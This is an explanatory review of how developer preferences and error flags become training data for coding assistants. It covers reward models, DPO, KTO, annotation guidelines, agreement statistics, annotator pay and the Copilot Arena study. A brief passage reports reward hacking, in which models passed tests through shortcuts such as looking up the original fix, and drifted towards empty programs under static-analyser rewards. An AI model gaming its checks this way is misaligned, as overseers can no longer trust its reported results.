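# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for coding assistants: collecting developers' preferences and error annotations

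## How developers' judgments of code become training data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or mark a language model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they liked more probable. For a coding assistant (a language model that completes code in an editor, answers programming questions or edits whole projects), the people are mostly software developers and the answers are mostly code. Most later work starts from the method used to train InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) paid about 40 contractors to compare answers, trained a second model to predict their choices, and tuned GPT-3 to score well with that model while staying close to its starting point.

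### One request, two answers

Suppose a developer types "write a Python function that reads a file safely", and the assistant writes two answers. Answer A uses three lines to open the file, read the text and return it. Answer B does the same inside a `with` block, which closes the file even when reading fails. It also specifies the text encoding and catches the error that Python raises when the file does not exist. The developer picks B. The request, the two answers and the developer's choice make up a *preference pair*, with B as the *chosen* answer and A as the *rejected* one.

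The label doesn't record why the developer preferred B. The developer may have liked the `with` block, or B may merely have looked more thorough. A second developer might well pick A because B swallows the missing-file error, which hides the failure from the rest of the program. A third might take "safely" to mean that the function should refuse paths outside one folder, and dislike both answers.

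Picking one of two answers on request is *explicit feedback*. Companies also collect *implicit feedback*, which they infer from behaviour, such as whether a developer accepts a suggestion or deletes it a minute later.

### From choices to scores

Because developers disagree, the usual starting point is a formula for the probability of a choice. The *Bradley–Terry model* assigns every answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

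$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"), $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If B scores 2.5 and A scores 1.5, the gap is 1 and the probability that a developer picks B is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

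Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same 0.73, so the scores have no fixed zero. A preference pair alone therefore cannot record that both answers are broken, and annotation projects have to handle that case separately. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators mark that neither answer was valid, and threw out every pair that received even one such mark.

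Nobody observes the scores directly. A *reward model* estimates them. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and training fits it to the collected pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them. If the reward model scores B one point above A and the developer chose B, the pair contributes 0.31 to the average. If the developer chose A, it contributes 1.31. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the scores order as many pairs as possible the way the developers did, with wider gaps where the choice was more predictable.

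Reinforcement learning comes in at the next step. The assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have moved apart: it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the assistant writes, and it equals zero when the two models agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

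The penalty exists because the reward model has learned only from answers resembling those the starting model writes, and its scores are unreliable for answers that differ much from them. If developers tended to choose answers with error handling, an assistant trained without the penalty might wrap every line in it. Length is the best-documented example of a feature that training can exaggerate in this way. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve generated code, cites a finding that rewarding length alone reproduces most of the gains of RLHF.

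### Training without a reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is slow and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible assistant takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the score gives

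$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the request. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the assistant itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

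Here $\Delta_w = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)$ measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. Before the first update the assistant is identical to its frozen copy, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the predicted preference for every pair is 0.5. To bring the file-reading pair up to 0.73 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of writing B over A must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Over a hundred tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time), that is a change of about 10% in each token's probability, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the assistant currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting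 could make the model degenerate.

DPO's loss depends on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall together. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. The starting model writes the chosen answer with probability 0.3, the rejected one with 0.2, and a third answer that nobody compared with 0.5. The loss reaches zero when these probabilities become 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the chosen answer rarer and the unexamined third one more common. In their experiments, on 2,500 pairs and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of the chosen code did fall during DPO, even after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. They argue that this does harm when the chosen program is already provably correct, but can help when a better one may exist that nobody has written down, as with faster code. The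 models are very small by current standards, though the example holds at any size.

### Four routes for a flagged snippet

If a developer sees only answer A and flags it as bad, the answer can serve as a *negative example*, which is code that training should make the model less likely to produce. Training can use negative examples in several ways.

To learn from a flagged snippet, DPO and reward models trained on pairs also need a better answer to the same request. This can be a second sample from the assistant or the developer's own repair. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built pairs from version histories, using a language model to turn the code before and after a change into a rejected and a chosen answer. The closer the better answer is to the flagged snippet, the more precisely the pair isolates the fault. If the flagged snippet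 leaves a file open, and the better answer closes it but also has different comments, length and variable names, the label applies to all of these differences. Liu and colleagues stripped the comments from one of their two training sets, partly because comments written by a model can make faulty code sound right.

A second possibility is to treat the snippet as a single example with a low reward, say −1. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest form of this on general chat data, giving every chosen answer +1 and every rejected one −1, without a reward model. This method matched DPO on every model they tested except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings.

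Full reinforcement learning needs more than stored judgments, because the assistant keeps writing new answers and each one needs a reward. That reward must come from a reward model, a program, or live users, as when a company treats acceptance of a suggestion as the reward. A common method is to sample several attempts at one task and train the model towards the better ones. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own model this way. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that many implementations divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group. Cursor removed this step because, when every attempt is equally correct, the spread is tiny and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences in behaviour.

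The third route takes the flag as it stands. KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers marked "desirable" or "undesirable", with no partner. Its loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

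and $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point $z_0$ stands in for the missing partner. It is an estimate of how far the assistant has drifted overall, so an answer counts as a gain or a loss relative to that drift. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable examples ($\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two fits), and they let the trainer correct for a lopsided dataset. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 when $\lambda_U$ is 1. On a 7-billion-parameter model they threw away 90% of the desirable examples and still did better than DPO. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, examples far from the reference point barely move the model, which gives some protection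 against wrong labels.

The last option is to filter out the snippet and fine-tune on what remains. This needs only the flag, but it teaches the model nothing about the fault and can do more harm than one would expect.

The best comparison on real coding work comes from Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026). For *The Verification Horizon*, the team collected 125,528 sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model, called a *model judge*, labelled each of the assistant's turns based on the engineer's reply. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly just move on to the next task. Such data contains few natural pairs, so it suits KTO better than DPO.

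The team first fine-tuned on all the text with equal weight and scored 41.8% on average across three versions of SWE-bench, a test of repairing bugs in real software projects. Dropping the text marked negative lowered the score to 37.2%. Giving that text half weight lowered it further, to 35.1%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. These swings are probably partly noise, and the 0.8 looks like a setting picked because it worked, but the loss from dropping the text is large enough to take seriously. The team attributes it to useful material in the rejected text, which is plausible, since an agent that ends with a wrong fix may still have searched the project and run its commands well.

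A version of KTO that treats each flagged stretch as one undesirable example did best. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. Each figure comes from a method's best checkpoint, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

### Why ask developers when code can be run

Code has an advantage over essays as training material because a computer can check much of it. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that a program computes. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes the standard form, which runs the model's program on unit tests in a sandbox and returns pass or fail. For the file-reading function, one test might create a small file, call the function and check that the returned text matches. Answers A and B both pass this test. A test with a missing file would separate them, but someone would first have to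 decide what should happen in that case, which the request did not specify.

Real requests are often shorter than benchmark task descriptions but require larger changes. In the tasks that Cursor draws from its own engineers' sessions, the median description is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines. In the public benchmarks Cursor uses for comparison, median descriptions range from 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and median solutions change 7 to 10 lines.

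Much code will not run on its own. Liu and colleagues note that a snippet may be incomplete or may need particular hardware or exact software versions, and that running it takes time. A suggestion in the middle of a half-written function has all of these problems. Even where tests exist, they may be the wrong ones. The Qwen Team found tasks whose tests required a typo in the output, and tasks whose instructions referred to private chat discussions.

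Tests are also vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In the same team's runs on the SWE-bench tasks, 28.57% of attempts passed the tests while using a suspect shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. A monitor that penalised these shortcuts during training cut that share to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

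The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) names readability, clarity and idiomatic style as qualities that objective checks miss and human preferences can capture. Wang and colleagues told their code annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says that codex-1, the model behind the product, was trained with reinforcement learning both to run tests until they pass and to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that colleagues review before it enters a project). OpenAI reports that codex-1 produces "cleaner patches" than o3, the general model it is based on, but gives only an example and no measurement.

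JetBrains, another maker of code editors, has measured the effect of preference training on its completion model. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, found that after ordinary fine-tuning the model still wrote verbose code and sometimes filled an empty method with a placeholder. They then applied DPO to pairs of better and worse completions. On the company's own benchmark, the share of completions identical to what the original programmer wrote rose from 30.4% to 42.7%, but on a public benchmark that runs the code, the pass rate fell from 55.9% to 53.8%. Because a model judge had labelled the pairs, the result supports preference training in general more than it supports asking developers.

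Rewarding quality alone also fails. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that models trained only to satisfy a *static analyser*, a program that looks for faults without running the code, drift towards short or empty programs, since an empty program has no faults. Laboratories therefore combine signals. Cursor rewards correctness, brevity and sound engineering, and adds separate rewards for coding style and communication. When its staff notice a bad habit, such as long trains of thought left in code comments, they write a new reward, so their judgment enters training as a rule rather than a label.

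A reward model can also combine the two kinds of signal. *CodeScaler* trains one to distinguish correct code from incorrect code, using preference pairs built from *on-policy data*, meaning answers from the same version of the model that is being trained. Rewards from this model outperformed rewards from running the tests. The Qwen Team trained directly on the feedback in its engineers' replies. It argued that if it used the replies to build a reward model, a stronger assistant would learn to exploit the gap between the scores and what users want.

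The evidence only partly supports using tests to judge correctness and developers to judge everything else. When Liu and colleagues compared developers with language models as judges of code, the developers tended to be more accurate on correctness, which tests already cover, and fell short on efficiency and security.

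## Paying software engineers to compare code

The criteria developers use to compare two answers depend partly on the project's instructions. The code part of HelpSteer3-Preference is an unusually clear example because Wang and colleagues published their instructions along with the labels. This part contains 8,857 comparisons, about a fifth of the dataset.

### Requests, answers and annotators

The coding requests come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. The team sampled them to match the collection's mix of programming languages. Python accounts for 38.2%, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS together account for 23.3%. No other language accounts for more than 6%.

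Two different models then answered each request. They came from a pool of 17 that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms allowed commercial use. The smallest was a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters, and the largest was Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. Many requests came partway through a conversation, and the team didn't want ChatGPT's text in the dataset, so it had models from the pool rewrite the earlier replies. A user's follow-up can therefore refer to something that is no longer in the assistant's reply. The team read about a hundred of these conversations and judged the problem rare.

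Annotators could also flag and skip a task, for example if it contained personal data, called for more than 2,000 words, or required the model to use files or software on its host computer. That last rule excludes most of what a coding agent does today, so the labels apply to code written in a chat window.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited and managed the annotators, who needed work experience in software engineering. About 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. For the general-purpose part of the dataset, which had no such requirement, 57% of annotators were in the United States.

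Candidates can easily claim work experience they don't have, so projects often add a test. For the original HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA gave candidates a training course and trial assignments, and admitted only those who passed. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues used the recruitment site Prolific to hire 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds. Candidates compared eight pairs of code snippets, identifying, for example, which snippet had more comments or was more modular, and were rejected if they made a single mistake. This test checks whether candidates can see how two snippets differ, but not whether they can tell which is better.

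### Instructions and house style

Annotators on NVIDIA's project first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and wrote up to ten sentences justifying each helpfulness score. They then compared the two answers on a scale of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where −3 means the first answer is much better, −1 means it is slightly better, and positive scores favor the second. The scale has no zero, and "neither response is valid" is a separate option.

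The guidelines tie these numbers to the earlier ratings. "Much better" requires a gap of at least two points in helpfulness and fits a pair in which one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. Correctness matters more than clarity. Annotators should normally ignore length, but if two answers seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Annotators could search the web but could not use language models, because a label copied from a model would reflect the model's preference instead of an engineer's. Scale AI took measures to enforce the ban, but Wang and colleagues do not describe them. Mokhova and colleagues looked for machine-written reasons in their own data by computing text statistics, reading the reasons, and comparing them with text from popular models.

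Annotators on NVIDIA's project had to give a reason for each comparison in one or two sentences, using a fixed form that started with a statement such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2". Such reasons help a project check its annotators, but they have been less useful for training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested their use in training in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the general-purpose predecessor to NVIDIA's newer dataset. A model trained to write the reason and then name the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. A model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0, and the best ordinary reward model they trained from scratch on the same comparisons scored 92.7.

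The extra instructions for code, on comments and established coding style (for which Wang and colleagues cite Google's style guides), can build one particular style into the data. Suppose two versions of the file-reading function are equally correct, but one has comments explaining its less obvious lines. An engineer whose own team avoids such comments still has a reason to prefer the commented version, and the label won't show that the preference came from an instruction. If enough annotators do the same, the reward model learns to score comments higher, and an assistant trained with it will write them for everyone, including teams whose rule is to leave them out.

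The written reasons suggest that annotators followed the guidance. Words about length or detail appear in 38.0% of the reasons for code and 31.3% of those for general requests. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the instruction about comments, but the code answers were also about a fifth longer, which may explain part of it.

Comments are a poor subject for a universal rule. When Mokhova and colleagues showed experts pairs that differed in one respect, the experts disagreed most about comments. Two experts' ratings on a six-point scale differed by an average of 1.93 points, compared with 1.49 for readability. Ratings chosen uniformly at random would differ by an average of 1.94. The experts weren't necessarily careless, because strong but opposite tastes can produce the same result. In a separate survey of 25 engineers, the team found that choices about comments depend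 on company and project requirements. An instruction like NVIDIA's probably makes the labels more consistent, but it does so by imposing one answer where good engineers differ.

### From several ratings to one label

Three to five annotators rated each pair independently. The team set aside any pair marked invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, the team dropped the pair. Otherwise, it rounded their average to a whole number.

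If four engineers rate a pair of answers −2, −2, −1 and 3, the team discards the 3, averages the others to −1.67 and records −2, meaning that the first answer is better. It discards the 3 whether the fourth engineer was careless or was the only one to notice that the first answer leaves a file open.

The scale has no zero, so when three ratings span at most two points, the annotators can disagree about which answer is better only if their ratings are a mix of −1 and 1. The average of such a mix always rounds to 0. NVIDIA released the pairs that rounded to 0 but did not train its reward models on them, so in every pair used for training, the three remaining annotators had all chosen the same answer.

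This matters for the agreement figure. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.897 for code, which they call strong. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If two engineers each pick the first answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by luck. If they actually agree on 80%, they have covered 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points, and kappa is 0.6. The weighted version also takes account of how far apart the ratings are:

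$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of pairs that one annotator rated $i$ and the other rated $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two had rated independently, but each had still given every rating as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the gap between ratings is squared, a four-point disagreement counts four times as much as a two-point disagreement.

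The team calculated 0.897 after filtering, which removes disagreement by design. If three annotators rated every pair by rolling a die with one face for each rating, their kappa would be 0. If the team then kept only the pairs whose three ratings span at most two points, 28% would remain, and kappa among those would be about 0.83. A high value after this kind of filtering is therefore weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed before it.

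Real annotators agree much more than random ratings would. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same filter removed only 10% of the tasks. But Wang, Bukharin and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.489 for the raw ratings, which rose to 0.843 after filtering and to 0.878 once they excluded the pairs that rounded to 0. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, puts agreement between individual annotators at 0.389 for the related HelpSteer2 data. NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations when they prepared the ratings for *HelpSteer2* (2024). None of these numbers concerns code, because the earlier datasets left it out and Wang and colleagues give no raw figure for the code comparisons in the newer one.

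### Ties and strength of preference

NVIDIA left out a "both equally good" option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments rather than code, provides some evidence for this decision. Some of its annotators never declared a tie, while others did so for up to 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that annotators sometimes declare a tie when other people can see a difference.

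Forcing a choice can also record a preference where a developer barely has one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chat assistants use what they remember about a person, describes a small test of how stable preferences are. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, on a scale that allowed "about the same", and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the project used only the "much better" labels to test its models.

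NVIDIA's rule for ties has another drawback. If three engineers see no difference between two answers and all follow the rule, the label records a unanimous slight preference for the shorter one, and the reward model learns to favor brevity even though none of the engineers did. On balance, a forced choice seems sensible as long as the annotator also records how strong the preference is, so that whoever trains the model can discard the weakest labels.

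Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also included preference strength directly in the loss. They multiplied each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the model scores the preferred response one point higher, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. Strong preferences therefore affect training as if they appeared three times in the dataset. This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 for models trained from scratch. The gain is small, and NVIDIA's team has since stopped using RewardBench because the best models were scoring close to the maximum and the formatting of some items revealed the right answer.

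Strength labels may also depend on who manages the annotators. The labels for code cluster around −2 and 2, while those for the dataset's multilingual part, managed by a company called Translated, cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to be decisive, though the multilingual requests may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. If the vendor is the reason, multiplying by $m$ partly weights comparisons by the vendor's habits.

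### Running the code and editing the answer

NVIDIA's guidelines include no instructions about running the code. An engineer who only reads two answers can easily miss that one of them crashes, especially when both are long and neatly formatted. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, collected preferences from people who could run the code, and argue that this makes the preferences more reliable. Some of their votes come from members of the public about whom the team knows little, so the team gave up control over who judges in order to let judges see what the code does. Running both programs also makes the preference label reflect the visible result more and the quality of the source code less.

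Another option is to have the annotator improve the winning answer. Meta did this for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the process in unusual detail. At each turn of a conversation, annotators saw answers from two different models, picked one, and marked it as marginally better, slightly better, better or significantly better. For some requests they then edited the chosen answer or told the model what to fix. This produced a ranking of three answers, with the edited one first, the original choice second and the rejected one last. The edited answer and the original usually make a close pair, which isolates a fault well. NVIDIA collected written feedback and edits separately.

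Meta repeated the process six times. After each round, it gave annotators its newest models, and it made the requests harder as the models improved. It trained the reward model on comparisons from every round, but for DPO it used mainly the latest ones, whose answers most resembled what the current model would write. For both, Meta used only the pairs labeled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the many weaker preferences it had paid for. NVIDIA's answers, by contrast, all come from 2024 models, so its pairs probably contain many mistakes that current assistants no longer make.

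Coding made up only 6.93% of Meta's comparisons. To give annotators better code to choose from, the company trained a separate code-expert model by continuing to train a partly trained Llama 3 on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. But it fixed many of Llama 3's coding faults with synthetic data, generating more than 2.7 million coding examples. According to the paper, human annotation could in theory have resolved these faults, but synthetic data was cheaper and did not depend on the annotators' expertise.

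### Recruitment and pay in 2026

AI companies often find engineers through intermediaries. Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI had used programmers from a startup called Turing for more than a year to check and improve its models' code. Google managers then approached Turing too, asking whether the job would take 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers and how soon the programmers could start.

On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed 350 coding roles. Advertised pay was typically between $35 and $140 an hour, with a median of $60. The site earns referral commissions, and advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, gives a range of $70 to $150 an hour in *Exceptional Software Engineers (Coding Agent Experience)*. Its average across all professions was $86, according to Fortune (2026). Malone's *AI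 companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports $100 or more for specialists. Scale AI varies pay with skills and local living costs. Wang and colleagues do not say what their annotators earned.

If one careful comparison takes 15 minutes and costs $15, three to five comparisons per pair cost $45 to $75. At that rate, 8,857 pairs would cost roughly $400,000 to $660,000, not counting the vendor's margin or the pairs that the filter removes. The 15 minutes is an assumption, based on the upper end of what *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) recommended for comparing two research reports. In that project, comparisons finished in under three minutes were flagged and redone.

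To join Mercor's pool, an engineer submits a résumé and does a short interview with an AI system, which takes about 20 minutes in all. Mercor then checks the engineer's background and sends invitations when a project fits. On the Python project's website, Mercor also advertised a longer-term annotation role at $90,000 to $200,000 a year. The advertised hiring process was much stricter, with a screening interview, a technical interview and a take-home coding or annotation task.

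Engineers in the pool work as independent contractors, and projects can end early. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), describes a former journalist called Katya who had to install monitoring software to work for Mercor. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the project stopped two days after she started. Not knowing the client would matter for engineers too, because it is hard to judge whether code suits a project without knowing what the project is.

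### From comparisons to rubrics

Katya's task was to write requests, ideal answers and a *rubric*, a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. According to an extract from a feature in The Verge, republished by beSpacific, AI companies have together paid billions of dollars for rubrics because fields such as finance and advertising have no equivalent of running a program to see whether it works.

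Although code can be tested automatically, engineers now write rubrics as well. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for software engineers* lists comparing model outputs alongside writing rubrics and reference implementations. The listing for its engineering pool describes questions that a passing test leaves open, such as whether the code's complexity is justified, whether a test checks the behaviour it is meant to check, and whether code that looks fine in review would fail in production.

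For the request to read a file safely, a rubric might award three points for closing the file when reading fails, two for reporting a missing file, and one for specifying the text encoding. The plain three-line answer would earn two points. The answer that uses a `with` block but hides the missing-file error would earn four. A preference label covers only the two answers the engineer saw, but a person or a language model can use a rubric to score any number of new answers, as reinforcement learning requires.

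Engineers do not have to write the rubrics themselves. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trained a rubric generator on the choices of 16 annotators, who only had to choose between reports and give a short reason.

A rubric makes house style explicit, so a company can at least read it and object. This may matter more as companies train their own models. Mercor, which has raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, wants to sell businesses the data and evaluations they need to adapt open models (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). A software company could then reward code that follows its own rules on comments instead of inheriting NVIDIA's. But a rubric doesn't score anything its writer forgot. An assistant trained on the file-reading rubric, for example, would lose nothing by opening files outside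 the permitted folder. An engineer comparing two answers, though, can notice an unexpected fault and vote against the answer that has it.

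## Showing developers two suggestions inside their tools

Paid engineers judge answers to requests that other people wrote, so they have to guess what the code is for, while developers working on their own projects already know. It is hard to get these developers to compare two answers without slowing their work so much that they uninstall the tool. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented attempt, a free extension for the code editor VS Code.

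Copilot Arena works like an ordinary code completion tool, except that it shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. When a developer stops typing for half a second, it requests code to insert at the cursor and displays both suggestions as grey "ghost text". Tab accepts the top suggestion and Shift-Tab the bottom one, and either keystroke counts as a vote. A developer who wants neither keeps typing. Developers cannot mark the two as equally good.

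The extension stacks its two suggestions, one above the other. If a developer stops after typing `with open(path`, an ordinary tool shows only the rest of that line in grey. With two stacked suggestions, the top one would continue the developer's unfinished line, while the bottom one would have to start on a new line. Pilot studies suggested that this mismatch confused people, so the extension repeats the start of the line in both suggestions. It also shows the two models' suggestions in random order and reveals the models' names only after the developer votes.

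### Waiting times and gaps in the middle of a file

Both suggestions appear together, so that a fast model gains no advantage from arriving first. The slower model therefore sets the wait, and developers vote less often when they wait longer. Ten models make 45 possible pairs. Chi and colleagues estimated from past records how long each pair takes, and drew pairs with probability

$$P(a,b) = \frac{e^{s_{ab}/T}}{\text{sum of } e^{s/T} \text{ over all 45 pairs}}$$

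Here $s_{ab}$ is a number for the pair of models $a$ and $b$, which an optimiser adjusts to minimise the expected wait. The setting $T$ limits how far the draw favours fast pairs. At very high values all pairs are equally likely, and at very low values the draw almost always picks the fastest pair. With $T$ between 5 and 10, the median wait fell from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. As a result, code from fast models is overrepresented, although every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

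Developers often insert code between existing lines, which is hard for chat models such as GPT-4o because they learned to write from left to right. If the cursor sits between `with open(path) as f:` and `return text`, the right completion is the single line `text = f.read()`, but a chat model may repeat the lines around it or indent it incorrectly. The team therefore prompted the model to repeat the end of the code before the cursor, write the completion, and then repeat the start of the code after the cursor. A program then deleted the repeated code.

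On 1,640 gap-filling problems, this method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49.0%. With one prompt format, however, it cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's pass rate by more than half. Still, without a method like this, developers' votes would mostly have reflected which models could format an insertion correctly.

### The pull of the top suggestion

In three months the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people, about seven votes each. Developers chose the suggestion shown on top 86% of the time. The order was random, so code quality can't explain this.

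Developers took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 to accept the bottom one, so they weren't simply pressing Tab by reflex. Those who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were more alike, as they would if they were comparing them, but those who chose the top one did not. Most likely, many developers read the top suggestion, found it good enough and took it. If so, their choice shows that the top suggestion was acceptable but gives no information about the bottom one.

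A rough calculation shows how much information could be lost this way. Suppose some developers always take the top suggestion, and the rest compare the two on merit and pick the top one half the time. For the top suggestion to get 86% of the votes, 72% of all votes must come from developers who ignore the bottom one, and the other 28% reflect a comparison. Real behaviour is surely less clear-cut.

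Early figures from Arena, which hosts the project's leaderboard, are consistent with this. Developers accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's code 86.7% of the time and Gemini Flash's 85% when it was in the top position. In the bottom position, they accepted 23.4% and 12.8%. Almost all of the difference between the models appears in the bottom position, so anyone training on such votes would have good reason to give a Shift-Tab more weight than a Tab.

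Random order mostly keeps the position effect from distorting model rankings, since each model gets the top position about half the time. But the effect still pulls all win rates towards 50%. The ten models' Bradley–Terry scores range only from −0.15 to 0.07, so the best model would beat the worst in about 55% of votes.

Chi and colleagues also checked whether the preferred model depends on the kind of work. The win rate differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between algorithm problems and front-end or back-end work for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. It differed that much between long and short surrounding code for 8 pairs, between filling a gap and continuing at the end of a file for 7, and between Python and all other languages for 3. Each pair had about 260 votes before they were split by category, so some of these differences must be noise, but the effect of the task looks real.

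These results reflect the models' abilities more than the developers' tastes. A model may lose on web pages because it writes them badly, even if developers want the same things on every task. Still, the results suggest that when collecting preferences, covering different tasks matters more than covering different languages.

### Suggestions without a vote

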